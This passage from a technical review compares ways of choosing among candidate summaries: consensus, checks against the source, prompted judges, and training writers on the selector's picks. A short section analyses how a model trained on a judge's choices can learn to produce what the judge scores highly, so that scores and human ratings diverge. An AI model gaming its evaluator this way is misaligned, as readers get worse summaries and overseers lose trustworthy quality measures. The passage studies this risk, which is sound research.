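Asking for the most detailed summary did better than asking for the most consistent one, capturing 51% of the ROUGE-1 headroom on reports and 42% on transcripts. Length may partly explain this. ROUGE-1 has the same form as the statement count above, so an extra word raises a score of 40.2 if it has more than about a 20% chance of matching a still-unmatched word in the reference. Words such as "the" and "of" can easily exceed that chance. If 60% of a summary's words match a 500-word reference, lengthening the summary from 252 to 273 words at the same match rate would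 raise ROUGE-1 from 40.2 to 42.4, which is the whole difference between the two requests.

A more detailed summary of a long report may well cover more of its main points, so the gain could also be real. BERTScore rose by 0.4 on reports and not at all on transcripts, which suggests that any real gain was small. Settling the question would require human ratings of coverage and faithfulness.

Later methods measure agreement without an extra judging prompt. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) criticizes the 2023 method because it adds delay and its judging model may be biased, and compares learned representations of the answers instead. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, also compare embeddings of the candidates. Their method consistently beat random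 selection in tests that included summarization, and its results changed more predictably with the number of candidates than those of methods that select using a model's evaluations.

### Agreement on single claims

Two long texts can agree on most points and differ on the one that matters, which a single similarity score hides. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, therefore measured agreement claim by claim. A model wrote ten short biographies of the same person, split each into separate facts, and checked whether each of the other nine biographies supported each fact. The system then kept the biography whose facts had the most support on average. These are the shares of facts that an automatic check against Wikipedia found correct:

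| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Average biography | 53.2% | 63.1% |
| Most consistent whole biography (the 2023 method) | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Biography with the best-supported facts | 58.2% | 66.5% |
| New biography written from well-supported facts | 67.7% | 73.1% |

Picking the most consistent whole biography barely helped the smaller model and slightly hurt the larger one. Counting support for individual facts helped both, but the largest gains came from writing a new text rather than selecting one. The smaller model also gave high support to some false facts, as one would expect if it repeated the same mistakes. The models wrote these biographies from memory, whereas a summarization system can check each claim directly against the source document.

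### Combining agreement with a check against the source

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, built a selector called ConSUM that uses both kinds of evidence. For each news article, a model writes 16 candidates and another 64 summaries that serve only as pseudo-references, meaning machine-written stand-ins for human references. The selector scores each candidate in two ways:

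- Consensus is the average of the candidate's scores against the 64 pseudo-references. The measure is MENLI, which uses a model trained to recognize whether one text follows from another or contradicts it.
- Consistency is how well the source supports the candidate. Either of two programs, FENICE or FIZZ, splits the candidate into short claims and checks each one against the article.

The final score is

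*w* × Z(consensus) + (1 − *w*) × Z(consistency)

where Z rescales each set of scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers set *w* to 0.75. At that weight, a candidate one standard deviation above average on consensus has to be three below average on consistency before the two cancel out. A false statement that many of the pseudo-references share could therefore survive a poor result in the source check.

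ConSUM keeps the pseudo-references separate from the candidates because the candidates should include as many good summaries as possible, while the pseudo-references should represent everything the model tends to write. In preliminary tests, using a separate random sample as pseudo-references almost always worked better than comparing the candidates with one another, and factuality scores improved as the sample grew. When the candidates also served as pseudo-references, similarity to human references peaked at 8 candidates on CNN/DailyMail and at 16 on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. ConSUM also takes a lot of computation, since 16 candidates and 64 pseudo-references require 80 summaries and 1,024 comparisons per article.

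#### The effect of the weight

To choose *w*, Soetedjo and colleagues averaged several measures of quality and factuality after rescaling them to a common range:

| Weight on consensus (*w*) | FENICE, CNN/DailyMail | FENICE, XSum | FIZZ, CNN/DailyMail | FIZZ, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (source check only) | 81.05 | 34.67 | 14.15 | 17.37 |
| 0.25 | 62.29 | 77.83 | 36.88 | 13.23 |
| 0.50 | 72.64 | 75.95 | 49.76 | 26.86 |
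| 0.75 | 81.05 | 77.52 | 71.08 | 55.03 |
| 1 (consensus only) | 68.86 | 39.70 | 69.69 | 76.19 |

The best weight depends on the dataset and the program that checks summaries against the source. With FENICE on CNN/DailyMail, a weight of 0.75 did no better than leaving consensus out, and with FIZZ on XSum, consensus alone did best. Some of the measures in this average compare summaries with human references, so references influenced the setting, as they did for SummScore.

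#### Results by dataset and decoding method

The main tests used three older summarization models (BART, PEGASUS and T5) and Llama 3 8B. The older models wrote candidates either by random sampling or by diverse beam search, a form of beam search that pushes the texts apart. The table shows how well the source supports the chosen summaries according to FIZZ, when the selector itself used FENICE:

| Candidates | No selection | Source check only | ConSUM (*w* = 0.75) | Consensus only | Oracle |
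|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, random sampling | 39.36 | 55.83 | 52.44 | 47.26 | 84.22 |
| CNN/DailyMail, diverse beam search | 68.44 | 68.89 | 65.85 | 60.60 | 92.69 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3 | 24.98 | 31.12 | 28.50 | 24.73 | 55.71 |
| XSum, random sampling | 16.91 | 28.84 | 27.79 | 26.21 | 51.10 |
| XSum, diverse beam search | 25.05 | 33.23 | 27.51 | 22.90 | 58.15 |
| XSum, Llama 3 | 22.11 | 27.38 | 24.35 | 21.42 | 50.80 |

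Adding consensus to the source check lowered this score in all six settings. Consensus alone did worse than no selection in four of them. But FENICE and FIZZ work on the same principle, so a selector that relies on FENICE has an advantage when FIZZ is the metric.

MENLI, by contrast, favors selection by consensus, because Soetedjo and colleagues use it both to measure consensus in ConSUM and to compare the chosen summaries with human references. On XSum with random sampling, its score for contradictions (where closer to 0 is better) was −31.15 without selection, −24.20 with the source check, −20.36 with ConSUM and −18.07 with consensus alone. Each kind of selector thus does best on the measure most like the one it uses to select. The researchers leave out results where the selecting and scoring measures are identical, but similar measures still overlap.

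UniEval, a trained evaluation model that neither selector used, gives a more neutral comparison. On CNN/DailyMail with random sampling, ConSUM's choices scored 83.34 on UniEval, below the 85.18 for the source check alone. With the other two kinds of candidates, ConSUM's choices scored higher by 0.60 and 0.28. These results don't show a consistent benefit from adding consensus.

The gains in word overlap were small. With random sampling on CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 39.96 without selection to 40.60 with ConSUM, while the source check alone reached 40.52. With Llama 3 on XSum, ROUGE-1 rose from 19.03 to 19.09. With diverse beam search on XSum, selection lowered ROUGE-L from 34.64 to 30.23. The summary used without selection is presumably the most probable text there, and the search makes the other candidates differ from it, so selection has to improve on a strong default rather than a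 random pick.

For the first of these settings, the oracle's ROUGE-1 is 51.85, so ConSUM captured only about 5% of the headroom. But the oracle chooses separately for each measure. For ROUGE-1, it takes the candidate that shares the most words with the human reference, and for FIZZ it may take a different one, so no real selector could match all its scores at once. Some of the ROUGE-1 headroom also reflects luck, since one of 16 candidates will often happen to use the reference writer's words, as candidate B did in the bridge story. On FIZZ, ConSUM captured 29% of the headroom in the same setting, and the source check alone captured 37%.

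#### What human readers preferred

Three crowd workers per article rated summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles on a five-point scale. BART had written the candidates by diverse beam search.

| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSUM with FENICE | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.63 |
| Consensus only | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.66 | 4.57 |
| No selection | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.71 | 4.56 |
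| ConSUM with FIZZ | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.67 | 4.48 |
| Human reference | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.87 | 3.92 |

ConSUM with FENICE had the highest average, but it was only 0.07 above no selection. The FIZZ version scored below no selection on every quality. Summaries chosen by consensus alone were slightly less factual and slightly more informative than those with no selection. The crowd workers did not rate summaries chosen by the source check alone, so we can't tell from their ratings whether consensus improves on that check.

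Soetedjo and colleagues report strong agreement among the raters, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, but for each article they used only the highest correlation among the three pairs of raters. Random rankings would average about 0.35 on that measure, so the raters agreed less than the figure suggests. The low ratings for the human references are better established, because experts in SummEval had already criticized references from the same collection.

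### Choosing before the summaries are finished

Generating a full pool only to discard most of it is wasteful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, therefore choose while the candidates are still short. Their method, ST-BoN (self-truncation best-of-*N*), works in three steps:

1. The model writes all the candidates in parallel until no two are identical.
2. It writes 20 more tokens of each. At every token, the system compares the model's internal activity across the candidates and notes which one is closest to the rest.
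3. The candidate that was closest most often continues to the end, and the system drops the others.

On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the method reduced the extra memory used during generation by more than 90% with ten or more candidates, and cut the running time by about half. The savings would probably be smaller for short news summaries. In the paper's illustration, the method chooses a candidate at token 38 of 359. Llama 3's CNN/DailyMail summaries in the ConSUM experiments averaged 139 tokens, so more than a quarter of an average summary would already be written by then.

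Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, with pools of 5 to 20 candidates. ST-BoN did better on ROUGE-L and human ratings than a trained reward model and a selector based on similarity of meaning, both of which read the finished summaries. The similarity selector did poorly. It is not obvious why the opening of a summary should be a better guide than the whole text. The researchers tested early choices directly on questions with known answers. Choosing by similarity of wording or meaning did little better than chance there, while choosing by the model's internal activity did much better. Even so, a selector that stops at token 38 can't detect a false statement in the last sentence.

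Early agreement can also be superficial. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 cases in which a model working on mathematics problems gave the same wrong answer at successive checks. In 57% of them, the model had not settled on any answer, and in another 19%, the format of the check had produced the apparent answer. The model had settled on the wrong answer in 25%. The experiment did not cover summaries, which differ because their opening sentences are part of the final text, but the result is a reason to test any early stopping rule against complete candidates.

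### References pooled from several models

Consensus can also select summaries to serve as references for another task. Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization*, needed to decide how much text to give a summarization model when each input consisted of about 100 documents. They had no human-written "gold" references for tuning this setting, so they made machine-written "silver" ones. Five models each wrote three summaries per input, and minimum Bayes risk selection kept the three of these 15 that were most similar to the others. A trained metric measured similarity by estimating how many facts two summaries share.

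For most models, the resulting settings worked better than giving the model the full input, so silver references can be good enough for tuning. The selection step, however, did not favor the stronger writers. Over 92 inputs, it kept 276 summaries. For four of the five models, there are also scores against the dataset's own reference summaries:

| Writing model | Summaries kept | Score against the dataset's references |
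|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1M 14B | 51 | 35.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 33 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 79 | 31.9 |
| ProLong 512K | 59 | 31.0 |

The two models with the higher scores contributed fewer summaries than the two with the lower scores. One possible reason is that ProLong and Llama write alike, since ProLong is a further-trained version of a Llama model. If so, related models in a mixed pool make each other's summaries more likely to be chosen, and adding another model from the same family would strengthen this effect.

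Pratapa and Mitamura also tried silver references from Qwen-2.5 72B alone, the model that consensus had picked least often. They report results with both these and the pooled references for 17 summarization models. Seven got better results with Qwen's references, three got worse results, and seven got the same. The average advantage was only 0.3 points, so pooling did little harm here, but it required five times as many summaries and did not improve the references.

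## Experiments that choose by scoring each candidate against the source

A selector that compares each candidate with the source document may catch a false statement that most candidates share, which a vote among them would keep. But Soetedjo and colleagues show a case where the source check alone favored a summary with a factual error. Selecting summaries this way has mostly brought modest gains, more in coverage than in faithfulness. Some researchers have also trained the writing model on the selector's choices, which brings larger gains but introduces a new risk.

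### SummScore

Six of the eight measurements in SummScore, the 2022 formula by Ravaut and colleagues, compare the candidate with the source. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BLEU count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT use existing neural networks to estimate similarity of meaning. The other two give higher scores to candidates with less repetition and to candidates of typical length.

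To weight these measurements, the method tries different sets of weights, using each set to choose a candidate summary for every article. It keeps the set whose chosen summaries share the most words and phrases with pseudo-summaries, such as each article's first three sentences. These pseudo-summaries stand in for references. The search runs for at most 1,000 trials.

The first tests used a version of PEGASUS that had never been trained on human-written summaries. It wrote 20 candidates per CNN/DailyMail article by beam search. These are the ROUGE-1 scores against the human references:

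| Choice | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Worst candidate | 26.64 |
| Random candidate | 34.89 |
| Most probable candidate (the top beam) | 35.47 |
| SummScore, fitted to the first three sentences | 36.92 |
| Oracle | 42.62 |

SummScore closes 20% of the gap between the top beam and the oracle, or 26% of the gap between a random pick and the oracle. Its lead over the top beam grew with the number of candidates, though each added candidate helped less. On the average of three ROUGE scores, the lead was 0.72 with five candidates, 1.01 with ten and 1.39 with 20.

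Choosing by a single measure, BERTScore against the source, gave 86% of SummScore's gain on this dataset. On WikiHow, a collection of instructions, choosing by ROUGE-1 against the source did as well as the full formula. SummScore also picked the longest of the 20 WikiHow candidates 64% of the time, so much of the selection there amounted to choosing by length.

Three graduate students compared SummScore's pick with the top beam for 50 CNN/DailyMail articles. On average, they found SummScore's pick more informative for 20.7 articles and the top beam more informative for 11.3, with the rest tied. For factual consistency the split was 19.3 to 14.7, which is too close to establish a difference. These candidates were a poor test of faithfulness because PEGASUS copied nearly all of its wording from the articles. Only 0.9% of the two-word phrases in its summaries were absent from the article, compared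 with 51% in the human references.

ChatGPT's summaries, from the GPT-3.5 model of 2023, were a harder test. The table gives ROUGE-1 for pools of 20, with the pseudo-summary that worked best on each dataset:

| Dataset | First summary | SummScore's pick | Change in average ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 40.79 | 42.05 | +4.2% |
| WikiHow (instructions) | 29.61 | 30.38 | +2.7% |
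| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 40.82 | 42.73 | +6.9% |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 30.48 | 27.97 | −10.3% |

On XSum, every version of SummScore lost more than 10%. It picked the candidate with the lowest ROUGE score for 12.5% of the articles and the one with the highest for 1.8%. Random picking would do each 5% of the time. Ravaut and colleagues suggest that sentences taken from these articles are too unlike the references to guide the weights. A user without references would have had no warning of the loss. But nobody rated the ChatGPT summaries, so readers might have liked SummScore's picks better than the ROUGE scores suggest.

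### Scoring with a prompted judge

In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) replaced the formula with a prompted judge. Their task was to summarize one political side's view in a single sentence, given opinion articles from the left and the right on a topic such as student loans. Llama 3.1 8B wrote nine candidates for each input. Qwen2.5 14B gave each candidate a score from 1 to 5 for coverage and another for faithfulness, and the system kept the highest-scoring one.

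Four political science students then marked the key points in the articles and in the summaries. Coverage was the share of the articles' key points that the summary included, and faithfulness was the share of the summary's key points that the articles supported. Selection raised coverage from 0.347 to 0.410 and faithfulness from 0.642 to 0.673, compared with a single summary from the same model.

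The average counts per summary show where these gains came from:

| Method | Key points included | Key points omitted | Unsupported points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single summary | 1.338 | 3.059 | 0.765 |
| Self-refinement | 1.412 | 2.912 | 0.794 |
| Debate | 1.368 | 2.971 | 0.735 |
| Selection from nine | 1.544 | 2.882 | 0.735 |
| Selection plus training on its choices | 1.721 | 2.500 | 0.618 |

Selection added about one key point for every five summaries but removed only one unsupported point for every 33 summaries. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it rises when a summary gains a true point, even if the false ones stay. In these averages, the extra true points account for nearly four fifths of the rise in faithfulness. A reader who mainly wants fewer false statements would therefore gain little from selection alone.

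The selected summaries were 9% shorter on average than the single ones, so length does not explain their better coverage. They also did not copy more from the articles. But the students rated only 75 summaries per method. If we treat the two groups as independent samples, the difference of 0.21 key points is less than 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The students also differed over what counted as a key point. When two of them marked the same articles, their excerpts overlapped by 67%, compared with 24% for random highlighting. Their markings of the summaries overlapped by 92%, though random highlighting also overlaps by 65% on texts that short.

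### Why a good correlation can go with poor choices

Before the main experiment, Ri and colleagues tested possible judges on summaries of known quality. Five graduate students highlighted the main arguments in 50 sets of articles. A language model rewrote the arguments as short key points and produced false versions with the meaning reversed. The researchers built 370 summaries by combining true key points with false ones or with points from the opposing side. For example, if a set of articles has four key points, a summary with two of them and one false point has a coverage of 0.50 (two of four) and a faithfulness of 0.67 (two of three).

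They tested each measure in two ways. One was its rank correlation with the true scores, and the other was how often it put the better of two summaries of the same articles first:

| Measure | Coverage: correlation | Coverage: pairs right | Faithfulness: correlation | Faithfulness: pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (Mistral 7B) | 0.707 | 73.9% | 0.706 | 53.7% |
| BERTScore | 0.527 | 81.5% | 0.366 | 65.5% |
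| ROUGE-L | 0.473 | 78.0% | 0.333 | 71.4% |
| AlignScore | 0.261 | 50.3% | 0.650 | 77.3% |

AlignScore is a model trained to estimate how well one text supports another. For BERTScore and ROUGE-L, the coverage columns use the share of the source's content found in the summary, and the faithfulness columns use the share of the summary's content found in the source.

The judge has the highest correlation in both cases, but other measures are better at choosing summaries. On faithfulness, the judge seems barely better than chance, although its correlation of 0.706 would imply about 75% accuracy under the normal model used earlier.

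Ties are a likely reason. A judge with five possible ratings often gives two summaries the same score, while BERTScore, ROUGE-L and AlignScore almost never do. Ri and colleagues do not state how they counted ties, but their other results suggest that they counted them as misses. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the faithfulness correlation rose to 0.735, the highest of any model they tried, while the share of pairs the judge got right fell to 34.3%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.439 and 18.8%. A judge whose scores rise with quality should not do far worse than chance unless many of its "wrong" answers are ties.

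Ties alone can produce such figures. A judge that used only two ratings and gave the higher one to exactly the best 22% of summaries would never rate a worse summary above a better one. Its rank correlation with the truth would be √(3 × 0.22 × 0.78), or 0.72. But it would give the two summaries in a pair different ratings only 2 × 0.22 × 0.78, or 34%, of the time. This is close to the result for Llama 3.3 70B. If the system broke ties at random, this judge would pick the better summary 67% of the time.

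Ties probably don't fully explain why Qwen2.5 14B, the judge in the main experiment, got only 51.9% of pairs right on faithfulness. Its faithfulness ratings put the summary with better coverage first in 67.1% of the pairs that differed in coverage, so at most 32.9% of those pairs can have tied. If ties were about as common among the pairs that differed in faithfulness, the judge ranked at least 15% of them the wrong way round. With ties broken at random, its accuracy on faithfulness would then be between 52% and 68%.

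The prompt may have caused some of these real mistakes. It defines faithfulness as the absence of factual errors, but it reserves the top rating for summaries that include all the main arguments and asks the judge to check for omissions. Qwen2.5 14B's faithfulness ratings correlated more strongly with true coverage (0.702) than with true faithfulness (0.616). The selector was in effect counting coverage twice, which fits the students' finding that selection mostly added key points. Leaving omissions out of the faithfulness rating might have helped the selector avoid more false statements. A finer measure such as AlignScore could also have broken the ties, but Ri and colleagues kept it for evaluating the results.

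### Debate and self-refinement

A system can use the same computation to improve one summary. Ri and colleagues tested a debate method in which three copies of Llama 3.1 8B each wrote a summary and revised it after reading the others, for three rounds in all. In self-refinement, one copy criticized and rewrote its own summary three times. Both methods added fewer key points than selection. Debate summaries had as many unsupported points as selected ones, while self-refined summaries had slightly more than a single unrevised summary.

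Running debates with up to nine copies and nine rounds, and self-refinement for up to 18 rounds, raised scores from automatic measures for coverage but not for faithfulness. On coverage, nine copies debating for four rounds or more slightly beat the version of selection that also trains the writer when that version reranked three summaries, but not when it reranked 18. Even four rounds with nine copies produces 36 summaries, and each copy also has to read the others' work.

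Selection had one advantage in this comparison, which was help from a different model with 14 billion parameters. Debate and self-refinement relied on the 8-billion-parameter writer to find its own mistakes. The results do not show how well revision would work if the larger model wrote the criticism. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate judges for feedback, human raters still saw a much clearer improvement in coverage than in accuracy.

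### Results with stronger writing models

*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared selection with revision using GPT-4.1, a much stronger writer. The eight datasets included news, conversations, book chapters and scientific tables. In the selection method, a judge scored several sampled summaries against the source for faithfulness, coverage and fluency, and the system kept the highest-scoring one.

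Selection and revision scored highest on ROUGE and BERTScore when the prompt contained no example summaries. Selection did best on short documents and revision on long ones. When the prompt included two examples, a single summary from a plain prompt scored higher than either method. For a developer who can find or write two good examples, adding them is a much cheaper way to improve summaries than generating a pool of candidates and using a judge.

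Selection did not make the summaries more faithful either, although faithfulness was among the judge's criteria. Its AlignScore was in the low to middle range of the 12 methods, while the plain prompt's was above average. Across the 12 methods, similarity to the references was negatively correlated with AlignScore (−0.685). Three of the methods were separate reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5) that scored low on similarity and high on faithfulness, so part of this trade-off may be a difference between models. GPT-5 had the best faithfulness scores without any selection.

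*Thomson* (2026) reports a similar limit for trained reward models on specialized, open-ended tasks. The best candidate in the pool kept improving as the pool grew, but the reward models' scores correlated only weakly with quality. Selection recovered 15% of the headroom, compared with about 40% when a model merged the candidates into a new answer.

### Training the writer on the selector's choices

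Writing and scoring many candidate summaries for every document takes a lot of computation. A developer can do it once for a large set of documents, then train the writing model to produce summaries like the ones the selector kept. After that, the system needs only one summary per document, though it can still select from several.

Ravaut and colleagues trained PEGASUS on SummScore's picks for 50,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, let the trained model write new candidates, and repeated the process twice. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

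| Writing model | Its own top summary | SummScore's pick from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.47 | 36.92 |
| After one round | 36.68 | 38.75 |
| After two rounds | 38.17 | 39.49 |
| After three rounds | 38.47 | 39.76 |

The paper's main result, a rise from 35.47 to 39.76, includes a final selection from 20 candidates. Training alone raised the score to 38.47, accounting for 70% of the total gain. This is better than selecting from the original model's candidates, and it requires generating only one summary per article after training. One round of training brought smaller gains of 0.32 to 0.59 points on the other three datasets.

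Ri and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of summaries. For each set of articles, the writer produced several candidates, and the judge's scores decided which summary in a pair was "chosen" and which was "rejected". Training then minimizes

−log σ(β × [log(*p*(chosen)/*p*₀(chosen)) − log(*p*(rejected)/*p*₀(rejected))])

Here *p* is the probability the model in training gives to a summary, *p*₀ is the probability the starting model gives to it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (0.1 here) controls how far the model may move from where it started. The formula makes the summary the judge chose more probable relative to the rejected one, regardless of the reason for the choice.

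After ten passes of writing, scoring and training over 1,716 pairs of left- and right-leaning article sets, the students' ratings reached 0.437 for coverage and 0.724 for faithfulness. Selection without training had reached 0.410 and 0.673. Unlike plain selection, the trained version clearly reduced unsupported points, by about one per seven summaries. Its lead of 0.38 key points over a single untrained summary is about two and a half standard errors, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

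#### How a judge's preferences become permanent

When a system uses the judge only to select summaries, a developer who finds a bias in the judge can replace the judge without affecting the writing model. Training the writing model on the judge's judgments puts the bias into that model, where replacing the judge doesn't remove it.

Suppose that 20% of a model's summaries open by copying the document's first sentence, and that the judge always prefers such summaries. A pool of nine contains at least one 87% of the time (1 − 0.8⁹), so 87% of the selected summaries have the copied opening. If the developer trains the model to imitate those selections closely, it will copy the opening in about 87% of its summaries, and after a second round in almost all of them. Switching to a better judge would then do little, because the pool would contain almost no other kind of summary. Consensus selection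 would not help either, because nearly all the candidates would share the copied opening.

Real judges may have preferences of this kind. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that, on one dataset, a judge seemed to favor a model that largely copied the first paragraph of the source documents, perhaps because the resulting summaries read more smoothly.

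SummScore's self-training shows some signs of the same process. Its weights for CNN/DailyMail came from matching each article's first three sentences, so training on its picks rewards a model for staying close to the opening. Ravaut and colleagues saw that the picks were mostly copied text and had another model paraphrase the quarter of them that copied most. This raised the share of new two-word phrases in the training summaries to 9.7%, but after three rounds the share in the trained model's own summaries was only 1.7%. The selector also came to rely on fewer measures. As the researchers refitted its weights after each round, the weight on BERTScore rose from 0.43 to 0.81 and the weights on variety and length fell to zero.

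None of this lowered the ROUGE scores, perhaps because the opening sentences of a news article already score well as a summary. It is unknown whether readers would notice the narrowing, because the students in that experiment rated only selected summaries from untrained models and from models trained on other datasets.

#### What the human ratings show about the risk

The ratings collected by Ri and colleagues are better evidence, because the students who rated the trained model's summaries had no part in the selection. If the model had learned only to raise the judge's scores, the students' ratings would have stayed the same or fallen. The scores and the ratings both rose, but the judge's scores may have risen more.

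The automatic coverage score came from Mistral 7B, using the same prompt that Qwen2.5 14B had used during training. It rose by 0.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 15% of the range, while the students' coverage rating rose by 9% of its range. AlignScore, which was not used in training, rose by 0.081, almost the same as the students' faithfulness rating (0.082). The scales are not strictly comparable, but this pattern would be expected if some of the apparent gain in coverage came from learning to produce what the judge scores highly.

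The students also looked only for key points, so they would not have recorded a change in tone, a loss of variety or a habit of opening every summary the same way. Training on a judge's choices could cause any of these. With enough training, the judge's scores and people's preferences can move in opposite directions, as Stiennon and colleagues found. Having people rate a fresh sample after each round of training would show whether their ratings have begun to diverge from the judge's scores.

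#### Pairs made without a selector

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) create the rejected summaries deliberately instead of relying on a judge's preferences. They start from a good reference summary, replace names and other details with false ones, and rewrite one or more sentences to add unsupported material, keeping the rest of the wording close to the original. They warn that if the two summaries also differ in style, the model may learn the style and ignore the errors. Pairs made by a selector have this problem because two sampled summaries usually differ in many ways besides their errors.

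Training on the pairs helped smaller models more. For Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, the faithfulness score was 0.72 before training, 0.73 after ordinary training on the reference summaries and 0.77 after training on the pairs. With 1.5 billion parameters, training on the pairs scored 0.02 higher than ordinary training, and with 3 and 7 billion there was no difference. The method needs a reference summary for each training document, so it suits developers who have references for some documents and want to summarize others.

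#### Training a whole pool

Rewarding each summary separately can teach a model to write the same good summary every time, which leaves a selector with nothing to choose from. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead trained Qwen3 8B to write four different summaries in one response and scored the whole set by the quality of the best one.

This raises the problem of how to divide the credit. Standard training gives all four summaries the same reward, so weak ones benefit from a strong one. Ai and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each member of a group according to what it adds, averaged over every order in which the members could join. If *R*₁ is the highest score, *R*₂ the next and so on down to *R*ₖ, the credit for the *j*th best summary is

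(*R*ⱼ − *R*ⱼ₊₁)/*j* + (*R*ⱼ₊₁ − *R*ⱼ₊₂)/(*j* + 1) + … + *R*ₖ/*k*

If three summaries score 5, 4 and 3, they share the first 3 points equally, the best two split the next point, and the best one gets the last point. Their credits are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to the set's score of 5.

On 100 scientific papers, the best of the four summaries had these average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Score of the best summary |
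|---|---|
| None | 0.654 |
| Same reward for all four | 0.658 |
| Reward for the best one only | 0.642 |
| Shapley credit | 0.672 |

Rewarding only the winning summary did slightly worse than no training. Ai and colleagues consider that reward short-sighted because it treats a summary that nearly won the same as a very bad one. The differences are small for a test of 100 papers, so the ranking of the methods is tentative.

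GPT-5.2 assigned the rewards by comparing each summary with expert notes on the paper's problem, method and results, so the training used references. The reported score also assumes that someone correctly picks the best of the four. A system without references would need a judge both to assign the rewards and to make the final choice, and if the same judge did both, any bias it had would affect both steps.

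## How often model judges agree with people about which summary is better

A selector has to pick the best of several summaries of the same document. Most published figures on how well judges agree with people measure an easier task, and a judge can score very well on those measures while choosing no better than chance.

### Three kinds of agreement

Researchers compare a judge's scores with human ratings in three ways:

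- To rank systems, they average each system's scores over all the documents and check whether the judge and the people put the systems in the same order.
- To correlate scores across documents, they put every summary of every document into one list and check whether the summaries that people rate higher also score higher with the judge.
- To test choices within a document, they compare only summaries of that document. They count how often the judge prefers the summary that people prefer, or calculate a correlation for each document and average the results.

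Only the last of these tests what a selector does. In this invented example, people and a judge rate summaries by two writing models, A and B, from 1 to 10:

| Document | People: A | People: B | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | B |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | B |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | |

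Across all eight summaries, the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's is 0.95, because both rate the first two documents' summaries low and the last two documents' summaries high. The judge also correctly ranks system A above the other. But people prefer A's summary for every document, and the judge picks it for only two of the four. The summaries the judge picks have an average human rating of 5.0, the same as random picks would get on average. Using the judge's ratings to choose one system, and then always keeping A's summary, would give 5.5.

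Ranking two summarization systems is an easy test for a judge because averaging over many documents hides its mistakes. If system A writes the better summary for 70% of documents, a judge with 60% accuracy prefers A's summary 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Over 1,000 documents, that judge has a more than 99% chance of ranking A first.

Real scores show the same gap. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the stored quality labels across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, against 25% for random choice, and captured 21.0% of the headroom. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and the captured headroom to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling good answers apart. Correlations can be just as misleading for summaries. In the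 metric test by Ri and colleagues, the judge with the highest correlation on faithfulness got barely half the pairs right.

Advice on testing evaluators doesn't always suit selection. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compared 12 ways of correlating automatic scores with human ratings and found that pooling all the texts in one list worked best overall. Pooling may be the right choice for comparing evaluation methods in general, but it also produces the 0.95 in the example above.

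### Metrics and judges in LLM-ReSum

Nguyen and colleagues compared 14 automatic metrics and six judge designs with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries. Their seven datasets cover news, scientific papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents. Three open models judged alone: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B and a model with 32 billion parameters called Linkbricks. The other three designs were panels of these models, using the rules described earlier: averaging, majority vote or a final decision by a "leader" model (Phi-4). The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings for news from SummEval, papers and reports:

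| Evaluator | News: accuracy | News: coverage | News: coherence | Papers: accuracy | Papers: coverage | Reports: accuracy | Reports: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best metric in each column | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.47 | −0.12 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Linkbricks 32B | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0 | −0.31 |
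| Average of three | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Majority of three | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Leader | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.57 | −0.03 |

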